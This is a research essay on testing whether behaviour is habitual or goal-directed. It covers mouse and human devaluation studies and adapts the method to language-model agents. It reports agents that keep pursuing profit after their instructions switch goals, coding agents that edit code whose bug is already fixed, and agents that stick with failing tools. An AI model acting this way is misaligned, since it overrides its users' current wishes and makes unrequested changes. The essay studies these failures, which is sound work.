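In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, Manusky, Green and colleagues (2026) found a clear effect of overtraining. They held each mouse's head in place with a steel ring so that researchers could later image single brain cells while a habit forms. The mice pressed a lever for a diluted nutritional drink, chocolate for some and vanilla for others. After learning to press, they trained for one day on a 15-second variable interval schedule, then on a 30-second schedule for two or seven days.

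Each mouse took the test twice. On one day it first had 45 minutes of free access to the flavour it had earned by pressing, and on the other it had the same access to the other flavour. It was therefore full on both days, but only the first treatment was aimed at the outcome of pressing. A ten-minute test without feedback followed. If $d$ is the number of presses after the earned flavour and $v$ the number after the other flavour, the devaluation index is

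$$\frac{d}{d+v}.$$

An index of 0.5 means the mouse pressed equally often on both days, and 0 means it did not press at all after filling up on the earned flavour.

Among the 27 mice, those with two days on the longer schedule pressed much less after the earned flavour (p < 0.0001). Those with seven days showed no significant difference (p = 0.63), and their index was significantly higher. The groups differed in the same way on a test that reversed the contingency, so that pressing delayed the reward.

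Perhaps the overtrained mice had not tired of the flavour. Manusky and colleagues measured how much the mice drank beforehand and found no difference between the groups. They also showed that mice can tell the flavours apart and drink less of the one they have just had, but for this they used eight other mice and gave them 90 minutes of access instead of 45. That check can't show whether the drink lost its value for any particular mouse in the main experiment.

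Another result makes failed devaluation less likely. The researchers used a drug and an engineered receptor to quiet the dorsolateral striatum, a brain region that earlier studies had tied to habits. Treated overtrained mice pressed less after drinking the earned flavour, while overtrained controls, who are among the 27, still did not. If the controls kept pressing only because they still wanted the drink, quieting this region should not have reduced pressing, unless it also changed how much the mice wanted the drink. There was no sign of that in how much they drank beforehand.

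### The dispute over human habits

Experimenters can devalue an outcome for people in more ways than for rats. They can let participants eat their fill of a food, remove the electrodes that delivered a shock, or announce that a currency is now worthless (De Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018, *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*).

Tricomi and colleagues reported in 2009 that overtraining produces habits in people. Their participants lay in a brain scanner and pressed keys when they saw abstract images, and each image and key went with one of two snacks. After either one or three days of training, the participants ate one snack until it no longer appealed to them. Those who had trained for one day then pressed less for that snack, while those who had trained for three days kept pressing.

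Three later studies did not reproduce the difference. De Wit and colleagues ran two experiments with a very similar task, and participants remained sensitive to the outcome after both short and long training. Pool and colleagues repeated the original experiment at several laboratories, and Gera and colleagues repeated it with participants in a scanner, as in the original. In both replications, pressing for the devalued snack fell by a similar amount on average after one day of training and after three.

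The Pool and Gera teams then each sorted their participants statistically by how much their pressing had changed. Both found that a minority accounted for most of the average fall, while the majority in both training groups hadn't adjusted. They concluded that the task creates habits within a single day. If so, two more days of training would make no difference, because most people who were going to form a habit would already have done so.

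*The evaluation of devaluation* (Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2026) argues instead that the same majority kept pressing because they still wanted the snack. They didn't have to eat what they earned, so even a full participant could collect food for later. Others might have stopped eating before they were full, pressed out of boredom, or assumed that earning more snacks meant performing better.

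One experiment that Eder and Dignath review shows how much the prospect of consumption matters. Participants pressed to earn two lemonades, and a cue associated with either one made them press more for it. The experimenters then added a foul-tasting substance to one lemonade. When participants had to drink what they earned straight after each block, the cue for the spoiled lemonade no longer made them press more for it. When they could take the lemonade away in bottles, the cue's effect vanished in the first block but returned in the second.

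As a manipulation check, Pool's and Gera's teams had participants rate the snacks before and after eating, and the average rating of the devalued snack fell significantly. But the average can fall even when devaluation fails for many participants. Suppose 70 of 100 participants lower their rating by 6 points and 30 don't change theirs. The average falls by 4.2 points, so the devaluation seems to have worked. If all 100 are outcome-seekers, those 30 will keep pressing for a snack they still want, and a researcher who checked only the average will wrongly conclude that they are acting from habit.

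### Money in place of food

To make the devaluation harder to ignore, Vázquez-Millán and colleagues replaced the snacks with money. They recruited 123 students and excluded 16 who hadn't learned which image went with which outcome, leaving 107. Pressing the right key sometimes produced a picture of a diamond or a gold bar, and each picture added the same amount to the participant's pay. One group of 55 completed two blocks of training in one day, and the other 52 completed twelve blocks over three days.

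A message then announced that one of the two outcomes would from now on reduce the participant's money. Participants rated how pleasant they found each outcome, from −5 to 5, and took a test without feedback, with three trials for each image. The researchers summarised each person's response in an index,

$$B = (v_{\text{after}} - v_{\text{before}}) - (d_{\text{after}} - d_{\text{before}}),$$

where $v$ and $d$ are the rates of pressing for the outcome that kept its value and for the devalued one. A person who adjusts has a clearly positive $B$, and a person with a habit has a $B$ near zero.

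Both groups pressed far less for the devalued outcome, and the reduction did not differ significantly between them (p = 0.166). This is only weak evidence that training length makes no difference, because a Bayesian comparison favoured the model without such a difference by a factor of only 1.62, and the sample was too small to reliably detect a less than moderate effect.

The individual results are harder to reconcile with habits that form in a day. The sorting again produced two clusters, but 71 of the 107 participants were in the sensitive one. Sensitive participants made up 56% of the group with one day of training and 77% of the group with three, so they were more common after longer training. Even in the other cluster, most of the 36 people had a $B$ above zero.

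Some of those 36 had stopped pressing for the devalued outcome altogether. The index misclassified them because it uses absolute rates. Someone who pressed 3 times a second for each outcome and then stopped for the devalued one has a $B$ of 3. Someone who pressed 0.2 times a second and also stopped for the devalued one has a $B$ of 0.2, close to the score for a habit. A proportional measure like the one used for the mice would be 0 for both.

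The devaluation also worked better on some participants than on others. Those whose ratings of the two outcomes differed less tended to change their pressing less (rank correlation 0.32). Vázquez-Millán and colleagues attribute small differences in ratings mainly to participants who misunderstood or missed the announcement. They also reanalysed the earlier data and found that the change in how much people liked the snacks correlated with the change in their pressing, at 0.20 in Pool's data and 0.28 in Gera's. The fall in hunger did not correlate with the change in pressing in either data set, so being full was a poor guide to whether a participant still wanted the snack.

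These correlations support the view that failed devaluation produced some of the apparent habits, but they are too small to show that it produced all of them. Noisy ratings, however, would make any real connection look weaker. The researchers had not planned these analyses in advance. In the money experiment, the less sensitive cluster still rated the devalued outcome far below the other one, so many of its members must have understood the announcement.

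Defenders of the one-day habit can also point out that the new experiment used money instead of food as the reward, devalued it with an instruction instead of by having people eat, and had no comparison group that earned snacks. Perhaps an explicit warning makes people stop and think. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues answer that other experiments have used instructions and still found habits that grew with training. In one, by Hardwick and colleagues, participants practised four responses for one session or four days and then had to change two of them. Those who had practised more made more habitual errors, but only when they had very little time to respond.

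Hardwick's result suggests that neither side can learn much from a test in which people press at their own pace, because a participant may have formed a habit and had time to override it. Three days of training may therefore still create habits, even though the three later studies and the money experiment remove most of the support for Tricomi's original finding.

### From a result to a conclusion about one individual

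If pressing falls more for the devalued outcome than for the comparison, this is evidence that the outcome's value guides the action. But a habit may still exist, as the experiments with time pressure show, and the animal may be acting for some reason other than expecting the action to cause the outcome. Balleine and colleagues attribute the fall in their rats' second action to Pavlovian learning, in which an animal links events that occur together, regardless of what the animal does. Smith and Graybiel note that such learning tends to respond to a change in the reward's value but not to whether the action produces the reward, so experimenters also test whether behavior depends on that contingency.

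If pressing doesn't fall, this suggests a habit only if a manipulation check shows that the person understood the change, no longer wanted the outcome and had no other reason to press, such as boredom or a wish to do well. The outcome used for comparison must also have kept its value. In both Pool's and Gera's data, ratings of the other snack fell too, and a person who has lost interest in both snacks will press equally for each even without a habit.

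Researchers can set a threshold for successful devaluation before the test and exclude anyone who doesn't reach it. In the example with 100 participants, this would exclude the 30 who still wanted the snack. If 5 of the other 70 then kept pressing at the same rate for both snacks, and had no other reason to press, habit would best explain their behavior.

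## Devaluation tests for language-model agents

A devaluation test for the expense assistant can follow the same stages as the test for rats. The counterpart of the lever press is an action that agentic training made more frequent, in this case resubmitting the form after an access error.

### Adapting the procedure

There are three main ways to make the outcome worthless. The experimenter can replace the task with a request for something else from the same page, such as a copy of last year's report. The user can say that nobody needs the report any more. Or the assistant can find evidence that the result already exists, such as a payment record for the same claim.

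Replacing the task devalues more outcomes than the other methods do. If the assistant is trying to complete the task rather than get the user reimbursed, a record showing that the user has been paid may not make completing the task less attractive, because the report is still unfiled. Instructions that request a different document remove that incentive too, because filing the report no longer completes the task.

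A model's weights stay fixed while it works, so it can learn the new value only from its context, the text it processes. The model should receive this information before the first access error. If the information comes just after a failed attempt, the model may interpret it as a comment on that attempt.

The test must also make stopping the better choice when the report is worthless. If another attempt has no downside, an agent pursuing outcomes has no reason to avoid it. The experimenter can add a small downside to both versions, for example by stating that every submission sends an email to the accounts department.

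The test needs to withhold feedback even when the model's weights are fixed, because the model still learns from what it reads during the test. If the form returned "This claim has already been paid", an assistant with a habit of retrying might stop after reading the message, much as a rat with a habit stops soon after tasting food it now dislikes. The form should therefore return the same access error in both versions. Repeated errors may make the assistant stop retrying even when the user still wants the report, but this can happen in both versions.

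The comparison version also needs a message, because extra conversation can disrupt a model's work. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, tested eight models on 414 tasks whose details arrived over several messages. Average accuracy was 55.4% when the user only supplied the details, 51.0% when the user also added clarifications that changed nothing, and 47.4% when the user proposed a change and then rejected it. The correct answer was the same in all three cases, and the new errors after a rejected change often contained the rejected content. A tester who compared a devaluation message with no message could mistake this general disruption for sensitivity to value. The two messages should be similar in length and subject, for example "Finance has already paid this claim" and "Finance has already paid last month's claim".

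In *When Users Change Their Mind*, Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) inserted messages changing the user's request at a comparable point in tasks of different lengths. They ran each of 165 web tasks once, replayed the recorded actions up to 60% of the way, inserted the message and let the agent continue. They also scored runs without the message against the changed request. In those runs, most models almost never succeeded when the omitted message corrected a mistake in the request, but succeeded much more often when it withdrew a detail. Withdrawing a detail is therefore a weak form of devaluation, since an agent can ignore the message and still do what the user wants.

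The manipulation check can use a copied conversation, as the comprehension questions about error messages did. The experimenter copies the conversation just before the first attempt and, in the copy, asks the agent what the user now wants and whether anyone still needs the report. Copying also lets both versions of the test start from exactly the same history, which is impossible with animals.

### The devaluation index

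The devaluation index that Manusky and colleagues used for mice also works for agents if we count attempts instead of lever presses. The index is $D = N_d/(N_d + N_v)$, where $N_d$ is the number of attempts after the outcome is devalued and $N_v$ is the number when the outcome keeps its value.

Suppose that, on a new set of forms, the assistant averages 8 attempts when the user still wants the report. If it averages 7 after devaluation, the index is 7/15, or about 0.47, close to the 0.5 that full insensitivity would give. If it averages 1 after devaluation, the index is 1/9, or about 0.11.

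The experimenter should add up the attempts across runs before dividing, because the index is undefined for a pair of runs with no attempts in either version. A low step limit can hide sensitivity to value, just as it can hide a cue effect. If the assistant would make 12 attempts after devaluation and 20 otherwise, a limit that stops it at 10 attempts in each version raises the index from 0.375 to 0.5. The raw counts also matter, because a chat checkpoint that makes only one attempt in each version scores 0.5 too.

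No published study appears to have run this full test on a chat checkpoint and an agent checkpoint of the same model. Everitt and colleagues list devaluation among the tests psychologists use on people, but their experiments measured whether language models use the abilities they have. Several other experiments include parts of the test.

### Replacing the task in recorded situations

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, came closest to the full design. They used three text-based environments: ALFWorld, where an agent handles household objects; ScienceWorld, where it carries out simple experiments; and WebShop, a simulated online shop. They selected points in recorded runs where the next action suited the original task. They then replaced the task with one for which that action was wrong, leaving the history, current observation and list of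 available actions unchanged.

In WebShop, the original task might be to buy a blue product and the replacement task to buy a red one, with everything else the same, so selecting blue would now be a mistake. Liu and colleagues replayed each situation to confirm that the recorded action served the old task and violated the new one, and that the agent could still complete the new task from there. This produced 458 pairs of tasks: 161 in ALFWorld, 125 in ScienceWorld and 172 in WebShop.

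They sampled five responses per pair under the replacement task and calculated source-action persistence, the share of responses that repeat the recorded action:

$$A_{\text{all}} = \frac{\text{responses that match the recorded action}}{\text{all sampled responses}}.$$

Most of the experiments used supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce recorded demonstrations. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned seven models separately in each environment, for 800 updates. Persistence was higher after training than before in 20 of the 21 combinations of model and environment. The table gives the percentages before and after training for four of the models, and also after reinforcement learning for one of them.

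| Model and training | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, fine-tuning | 1.4 → 21.1 | 0.5 → 10.2 | 10.0 → 8.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuning | 0.6 → 14.3 | 0.6 → 6.6 | 7.4 → 12.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuning | 2.6 → 42.9 | 0.0 → 16.3 | 0.1 → 19.5 |
| Ministral-8B, fine-tuning | 6.0 → 55.0 | 2.2 → 33.1 | 4.9 → 22.9 |
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 1.4 → 12.6 | 0.5 → 2.6 | 10.0 → 34.8 |

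Liu and colleagues suggest that a model can learn to predict a demonstrated action by checking the task or by continuing a familiar sequence of operations. Both fit the demonstrations equally well, so training doesn't favour the one that would still work after the task changes.

The increase is consistent with habit, but source-action persistence measures only how often the model chooses the recorded action after devaluation. A devaluation index also accounts for how often the model chooses that action under the original task, which training should also increase. In ALFWorld, Qwen3-8B's persistence rose from 3.5% after 20 updates to 14.3% after 800. If it chose the recorded action under the original task 15% of the time after 20 updates and 60% after 800, the index would be 0.19 at both points, and the model would be no less sensitive to the task. Responses that the scoring program couldn't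 interpret also counted as non-matches, so a model that merely learned the required format could appear more persistent.

The models may have persisted because they overlooked the new task. In one variant, Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on demonstrations that restated the task before each action, and persistence still rose. In one case, the model correctly wrote that it had to put two cellphones in the safe, then put the one it was holding in a drawer, as in the recorded run, so it had evidently read the new task. But restating a task is easier than working out which action serves it, and one example can't show how often the model understood both the task and the right action and still repeated the old one.

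Liu and colleagues also measured attention, the weights that determine how much a model draws on each part of the text when it processes another part. They fed every checkpoint the same 500 recorded prompts and responses per environment and averaged the weights from the response to each token (a word-like unit) of the task description. Over fine-tuning, attention to the task description fell overall and attention to the current observation rose. In 20 of the 21 combinations, most of the individual attention components gave the task less weight at the end. This doesn't prove that the models used the task less, because information about it can also reach the response through later parts of the text, which is why the researchers ran the task-replacement test.

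Their remedy adds a penalty during fine-tuning. Let $L_{\text{src}}$ measure how improbable the model finds a recorded response under its own task, and $L_{\text{rep}}$ how improbable it finds the same response under a similar but different task. The ratio $\rho = L_{\text{rep}}/L_{\text{src}}$ is high when the model recognises that the response fits only one of the tasks. If $\rho_0$ is the ratio before training, the penalty for each example is

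$$0.3 \times \max(0, \log \rho_0 - \log \rho).$$

The penalty applies only when the ratio falls below its starting value. It lowered Qwen3-8B's persistence and raised its average success rate on unfamiliar kinds of task from 42.5% to 47.6%. Choosing the alternative tasks at random helped little, possibly because a response to an unrelated task was already improbable.

Liu and colleagues tested reinforcement learning less extensively, applying it only to Qwen3-4B for 200 updates. Persistence rose in all three environments, most of all in WebShop, where fine-tuning had slightly reduced it in the same model. A version of the remedy adapted for reinforcement learning reduced final persistence to 8.6%, 1.1% and 28.4%. These results make it plausible that agentic training strengthens habits, but they come from one small model and lack the comparison under the original task that the index requires.

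In a further experiment on newer and larger models, Liu and colleagues replaced the task description with the meaningless text "xxxx" and told the models that they could ask for clarification. GPT-5.6 Sol still acted in 81.3% of responses in ALFWorld, 36.7% in ScienceWorld and 94.6% in WebShop. In ALFWorld, it acted in 99.7% of responses when earlier steps suggested an obvious next operation, and in 28.9% when they left a choice open.

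An outcome-seeker might also act in these cases, because the history contains clues about what the user wanted. For example, Qwen3.5-Plus noted that the goal was missing, reasoned that an earlier click on grey suggested the user wanted grey, and bought the product. A test with a missing goal is therefore a poor substitute for a test with a devalued goal.

### Switching goals partway through

An agent can also build up a pattern of action within a single conversation. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had four models act as portfolio managers, buying and selling stocks through tools. In one design, the instructions set a permanent goal of minimising emissions but told the agent to maximise profit first, until the fund reached a certain size. The agent had to check the fund's size itself and then switch goals. After that point, profit no longer mattered, so continuing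 to pursue it was like continuing to press a lever for a devalued food.

Arike and colleagues varied how long the agent pursued profit before the switch and then observed ten more steps. They scored two kinds of failure. Drift through action is the share of available money that the agent put into low-emission stocks in a baseline run, where it pursued low emissions from the start, minus the share it put into them after the switch. If the agent put in 80% in the baseline run and 60% after the switch, the drift is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. Drift through inaction is the excess share of the final portfolio still in stocks chosen for profit, which the instructions told the agent to sell.

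All four models drifted more after longer periods of pursuing profit, but by very different amounts. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no drift through action in 240 runs, including some with 64 steps of profit-seeking, and only a little drift through inaction. The models failed to sell more often than they bought the wrong stocks.

The trend resembles the effect of overtraining in rats, but these models had practised the action only in their context, with no change to their weights. To see why practice mattered, Arike and colleagues replaced the profit-seeking period with a single token repeated to the same length. Drift was much lower in most cases, so text length alone didn't explain the drift. When they instead replaced the agent's earlier messages and tool calls with meaningless sentences, drift rose with the number of sentences. This suggests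 the models were copying the pattern of their earlier responses, although most correlations with the original drift scores were not statistically significant.

Some of these agents may also have lost track of the goal. Arike and colleagues asked each agent what its goal was at the end of runs that combined the switch with messages urging it to seek profit. GPT-4o mini named the wrong goal in a large majority of runs, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet never did. An agent that sincerely reports that it is still supposed to make a profit fails the manipulation check, because its purchases could be in pursuit of the wrong outcome rather than habitual.

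*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with newer models and the two goals reversed. The newer models consistently identified the new goal after the switch, but several still failed to pursue it fully. When they took over a long run that GPT-4o mini had begun, most put new money into the right stocks but kept the old ones. This doesn't fit a simple habit of buying the same kind of stock. The agents may not have understood that they had to sell existing holdings. In a related experiment, GPT-5-mini no longer drifted when it was told more explicitly to use the whole budget, including current holdings.

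Menon and colleagues also changed the goal without telling the agent. After 15 steps of maximising profit, they rewrote the original instructions to call for minimising emissions and left the agent's earlier actions in place. The GPT and Gemini models switched reliably. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently continued as before, while the version of Sonnet that reasons before acting usually switched. The researchers could not tell whether the models that continued had missed the change or had noticed it and carried on. A manipulation check would help to distinguish these two cases.

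### Stopping as a learned rule

An assistant that stops as soon as the user says nobody needs the report has an index of 0, but it may only be following a learned rule to stop when it reads such sentences. Task replacement has the same problem, because a model could have one habit for tasks that mention red and another for tasks that mention blue.

The objection applies only if the assistant stops. If the assistant understands the user's statement and keeps submitting the form, neither a rule about instructions nor the value of the reimbursement can explain its behavior. An explicit statement is therefore more informative when the agent ignores it than when it obeys, provided that the manipulation check succeeds and the agent isn't pursuing a completed form as an outcome in itself.

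A payment record, by contrast, is more informative if the assistant stops than if it continues. Nobody has told the assistant to stop, so if it does, it has probably connected the payment with the purpose of the report. If it continues, it may have overlooked the record, failed to realise that the payment was for the same claim, or decided that the user's original request still stood.

Menon and colleagues tested instruction-following separately by giving agents one goal in the developer's instructions and a contradictory one in a user message. Qwen3-235B was among the better models at keeping to the developer's goal, but it failed to switch when that goal changed. The Gemini models usually followed the user instead, yet they switched reliably when the developer's goal changed. Obeying the developer in a direct conflict therefore didn't predict which models would switch. These results don't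 rule out the objection, because a model could have a rule for following new instructions that a long run of contrary actions overrides.

### When the agent must infer that the work is done

Coding agents often receive reports of bugs that someone has already fixed. In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) took 200 real bug reports, applied the correct fix in advance and gave each report to an agent as if the bug were still there. The agents should have left the code unchanged, although they could add tests or comments. Across five models, agents made unnecessary changes in 35% to 65% of cases.

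Gloaguen and colleagues also measured how often two of the models resolved the same kind of report when the bug was still present. An agent can't resolve a bug without editing the code, so its edit rate on real bugs must lie between its resolution rate and 100%. These limits give a range for a devaluation index based on edits instead of attempts. With the plain report, for example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 edited code that was already fixed in 35% of cases and resolved 72% of real bugs, so its index lies between 35/135 and 35/107.

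| Instruction with the report | Sonnet 4.6: edits to fixed code | Sonnet 4.6: index | GPT-5.4 mini: edits to fixed code | GPT-5.4 mini: index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.0% | 0.26–0.33 | 39.5% | 0.28–0.39 |
| Edit the code to address the report | 43.5% | 0.30–0.38 | 63.5% | 0.39–0.48 |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it | 34.5% | 0.26–0.33 | 52.5% | 0.34–0.44 |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it or make no changes if it is gone | 19.5% | 0.16–0.21 | 11.5% | 0.10–0.15 |

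On this measure, both models were sensitive to whether the bug was still there, but how sensitive they were depended heavily on the wording of the instruction. The last instruction is close to explicit devaluation, because it tells the agent what to do if the work is already done. The objection about learned rules therefore applies to its low index.

The records of Sonnet 4.6's actions help to show whether it edited the code because it hadn't noticed that the bug was gone, or noticed and edited anyway. With no added instruction, Sonnet left the code alone in 130 runs and edited it in 70. Gloaguen and colleagues had another model read the tool calls and judge whether Sonnet had recognised that the bug was gone. It judged that Sonnet had done so in 90.8% of the runs without edits (about 118) and 25.7% of those with edits (about 18). Sonnet edited the code in 13% of the 136 runs in which it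 was judged to have recognised the fix, and in 81% of the other 64.

Most of the unnecessary edits therefore seem to happen because the agent didn't notice that something had changed. These counts are approximate, because the judging model agreed only partly with human readers. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes similar failures in other settings, where agents type into the wrong page or issue follow-up commands because they didn't notice that an earlier step had failed.

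But Sonnet sometimes recognised the fix and edited the code anyway. When told to reproduce the bug and then fix it, Sonnet recognised the fix in 79.5% of runs and left the code alone in only 65.5%, so this must have happened in at least 14% of runs. When the instruction also allowed it to make no changes, it recognised the fix about as often (81.0%) but left the code alone in 80.5% of runs. The edits under the first instruction could come from a habit of producing a patch, or from an agent that wanted to satisfy the instruction and saw no other acceptable way. Gloaguen and colleagues suspect that reinforcement learning on tasks that always require a change is responsible, but they compared finished models and did not test this.

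They also ran a control that weakens the evidence of restraint. In 150 cases, they applied a faulty patch from a weaker model, so the code still needed work. With no added instruction, Sonnet edited the code in only 29.3% of these cases and GPT-5.4 mini in 22.7%. With these cases as the comparison, the index is 35.0/(35.0 + 29.3) = 0.54 for Sonnet and 0.64 for GPT-5.4 mini, so neither model edited less when the bug was really gone.

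This comparison is inexact because the 150 cases were harder than the original 200. The models may have tried to check the faulty patches and failed, and Arghal and colleagues warn that consistent failure can reflect limited ability rather than a missing goal. But the models could also have treated any sign of a recent fix as a cue to stop. A devaluation test should therefore pair each case where the work is done with one that looks just as finished but still needs work.

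In the expense example, both versions can use the same sentence, "Finance paid your Lisbon claim on Monday", which the assistant reads before it opens the form. The report on the form is for the Lisbon trip in one version and for a trip to Madrid in the other. An assistant that habitually stops at news of a payment would make the same number of attempts in both versions, while one that pursues the outcome and understands the sentence would stop only when the report is for Lisbon.

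## Changing whether the action still produces the outcome

A devaluation test changes the outcome's value. An experimenter can instead keep that value the same and change whether the action still produces the outcome. If it no longer does, an agent pursuing the outcome should stop taking the action, while an agent acting from habit should continue.

The usual measure of contingency is

$$\Delta P = P(O \mid A) - P(O \mid \neg A),$$

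the probability of the outcome $O$ if the agent takes the action $A$, minus its probability if the agent doesn't. When $\Delta P$ is zero the action is useless, and when it is negative the action makes the outcome less likely.

In every version of the expense example, the user still wants the report filed. To make retrying useless, the experimenter locks the account so that only an administrator can open it, which makes $\Delta P$ 0. To make retrying harmful, the experimenter could add a system that files saved drafts overnight and succeeds 90% of the time. Resubmitting the form cancels the overnight filing and works 60% of the time, so $\Delta P$ is 0.6 − 0.9 = −0.3. With the earlier values of 10 for a filed report and −1 for each attempt, resubmitting once is worth 5 and waiting is worth 9.

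Unlike devaluation, the locked account test doesn't require the experimenter to know exactly what the agent is pursuing, because retrying can't produce the reimbursement, the completed form or the confirmation screen. Results from the overnight system are harder to interpret, since an agent that values the confirmation screen still has a reason to resubmit.

Making the action less effective is not enough to reveal a habit. If $\Delta P$ falls from 0.6 to 0.3 and acting has no downside, an outcome-seeker should keep acting as often as before. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2025) raises this objection to an earlier study of people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Those patients responded more than healthy participants mainly when the contingency was low but still positive, so their extra responses could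 have been a sensible way to earn rewards.

### A test on people

Molinero and colleagues therefore used a negative contingency. In the first of their three experiments, 50 students watched a shape on a screen for two minutes at a time and could press a key once a second. During training, a press earned coins with probability 0.6 and not pressing earned nothing. Over three days, one shape appeared in 24 training blocks and another in 6. In the test, a press still earned coins with probability 0.6, but not pressing earned them with probability 0.9.

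Participants found it no harder to stop pressing for the overtrained shape than for the other, contrary to what we would expect if long training creates habits. The share of one-second windows with a press fell from 0.90 to 0.38 for the overtrained shape and from 0.88 to 0.36 for the other. A Bayesian comparison favoured the absence of an overtraining effect by a factor of about 7.

The one hint of an effect came from analyzing only each participant's first test, where pressing for the overtrained shape seemed slightly more persistent (p = 0.062). The researchers then repeated the experiment with 147 people, planning that comparison in advance, and the difference did not reappear.

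Participants still pressed in more than a third of the windows. Some may have formed habits even after short training, but at least some were pursuing coins in the mistaken belief that pressing caused them. After each block, participants rated how far pressing caused or prevented the coins, from 100 to −100, and those who kept pressing more tended to rate it as more effective. The group average doesn't show this because ratings varied widely. For the overtrained shape, the mean was −26, which is correct in direction, but the standard deviation was 68.

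The experiments don't rule out that habits formed. Molinero and colleagues suggest that holding back a press may be too easy a test for people who have time to think.

This test can also give a different result from devaluation. The two agreed in the overtrained mice of Manusky and colleagues. But Molinero and colleagues cite studies in which damage to hippocampal structures, or disruption of particular connections in the brain, made rats insensitive to a changed contingency but left them sensitive to devaluation, so the two kinds of sensitivity depend on partly different brain circuits. In the outcome-seeking rule, this test changes $P$ and devaluation changes $V$, and an agent may update one without the other. For example, the expense assistant might understand at once that nobody needs the report, yet fail to infer from repeated errors that retrying is useless.

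### Tools that stop working without warning

*Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) is the closest counterpart for language-model agents. It adapts the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which a person sorts cards by a rule that changes without warning. Ye gave agents three groups of meeting-scheduling tools (A, B and C) that did the same job under different names. Only one group worked at a time, and the others returned a failure with no explanation. Group A worked through turn 15, then group B took over.

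After turn 40, Ye saved each session and continued it in three ways: B kept working, A started working again, or C worked for the first time. All three had the same history, so the first, in which nothing changed, served as a control. The table compares that control with the change to C, over 16 runs per model.

| Model | Turns without any call to the working group: no change → change to C | Requests completed: no change → change to C |
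|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2.5 | 0% → 39% | 100% → 60% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 6% → 34% | 94% → 66% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 19% → 57% | 80% → 39% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2% → 13% | 98% → 87% |

The control matters most for Gemini, which left out the working tools in 19% of turns even when nothing changed. The change therefore accounts for about 38 of the 57 percentage points.

Ye's main score is harder to interpret. If $s_k$ is the share of calls that go to the working group after change $k$, the score is the product of these shares:

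$$\Phi = \prod_{k=1}^{K} s_k.$$

An agent that calls all three groups once per turn has a share of one third each time. After two changes it scores 1/9, or about 0.11, even though it completes every request. GPT-5.5 came close to this pattern after the change to C, scoring 0.14 and completing 87% of requests. Its extra calls also depended on what the tools seemed to offer. In a cloud-storage task, it used all five groups when they were described as parts of one service, and about one when they were described as rival providers.

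An agent can be stuck in an old routine only if it had adopted that routine, so Ye checked whether at least 80% of calls went to B in the last five turns before the change. This was true in 12 of the 16 DeepSeek runs and 10 of the 16 Gemini runs, but in only 2 runs each for GPT-5.5 and MiMo. When DeepSeek and Gemini had settled on B and later missed the working tools, they almost always went back to B. MiMo's failures mostly came from never having settled on one group.

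An agent that returns to the old tools isn't necessarily acting from habit. In one DeepSeek run, the agent had relied on group A from the start and kept calling it after both changes. It noted that all the calls had failed, took a meeting time from a separate time-zone tool and drafted the email anyway. It may have considered the job done and so had little reason to look for other calendar tools. A stricter test would ensure that no other tool supplies the answer.

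Announcing the change should help an agent that hasn't noticed it. Ye reran one sequence of changes with failure messages that described the tool as temporarily unavailable, and GPT-5.5's and DeepSeek's scores barely changed. I wouldn't conclude much from this, because each model had only four or five such runs, and "temporarily" gives an outcome-seeking agent a reason to try the same tool again on the next turn. A better announcement would tell the agent that the group will not work again in this session, without naming the replacement.

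An explicit strategy had a much larger effect. Ye told the agents to reuse whichever tool had just succeeded, to switch groups after a failure and to avoid mixing groups. GPT-5.5's average score rose from 0.14 to 0.86 and DeepSeek's from 0.38 to 0.74, while MiMo's (0.13 to 0.15) and Gemini's (0.25 to 0.32) changed little. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek could therefore detect the failures and act on them. It is less clear why they hadn't done so without the instruction. Part of GPT-5.5's gain must also come from the ban on mixing groups, which raises the score directly.

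### Slow learning from noisy results

In Ye's test, the right tools always work, so a single failure is strong evidence of a change. When an action succeeds only some of the time, even a good learner needs several failures before it switches. A common model of this process, the Rescorla–Wagner rule, updates the estimated value $V$ of the chosen action after each reward $r$:

$$V \leftarrow V + \alpha\,(r - V).$$

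The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how much one result changes the agent's estimate of an action's value. Suppose an agent values its usual action at 0.75 and the alternative at 0.4, and the usual action stops producing any reward. With a learning rate of 0.3, the estimate for the usual action falls to 0.53 and then 0.37, so the agent switches after two failures. With a rate of 0.1, it switches after six. The slower agent looks more habitual, although both are revising their estimates.

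Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026), in *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, fitted this model to the choices of DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 in a bandit task, where each LLM chose 100 times between two options with fixed odds. The typical learning rates were low, between 0.09 and 0.33, and in nearly every condition the LLMs strongly favoured whichever option had the higher estimate. This supports slow learning as an explanation, but the fitted model had no term for a tendency to repeat choices regardless of their results, so such a habit could show up as a low learning rate. The LLMs also had to answer with a single token, which left them no room to reason.

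*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) tested Centaur, a language model trained on data from psychology experiments, on two options that paid off 80% and 20% of the time. After 50 trials the odds swapped. Centaur's choices shifted only weakly on average, and in some runs it chose the first option throughout. To judge whether an agent adapts too slowly, the experimenter can compare it with an ideal learner.

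An ideal learner knows the two sets of odds and knows that they might swap. Each failure of the first option multiplies its odds that a swap has happened by 0.8/0.2 = 4, and each success divides them by 4. Even if the learner starts at 1,000 to 1 against a swap, five more failures than successes make a swap more likely than not, since $4^5 = 1024$. After a real swap, that takes about eight trials on average. By this standard, an agent that never switches in 50 trials is extremely rigid.

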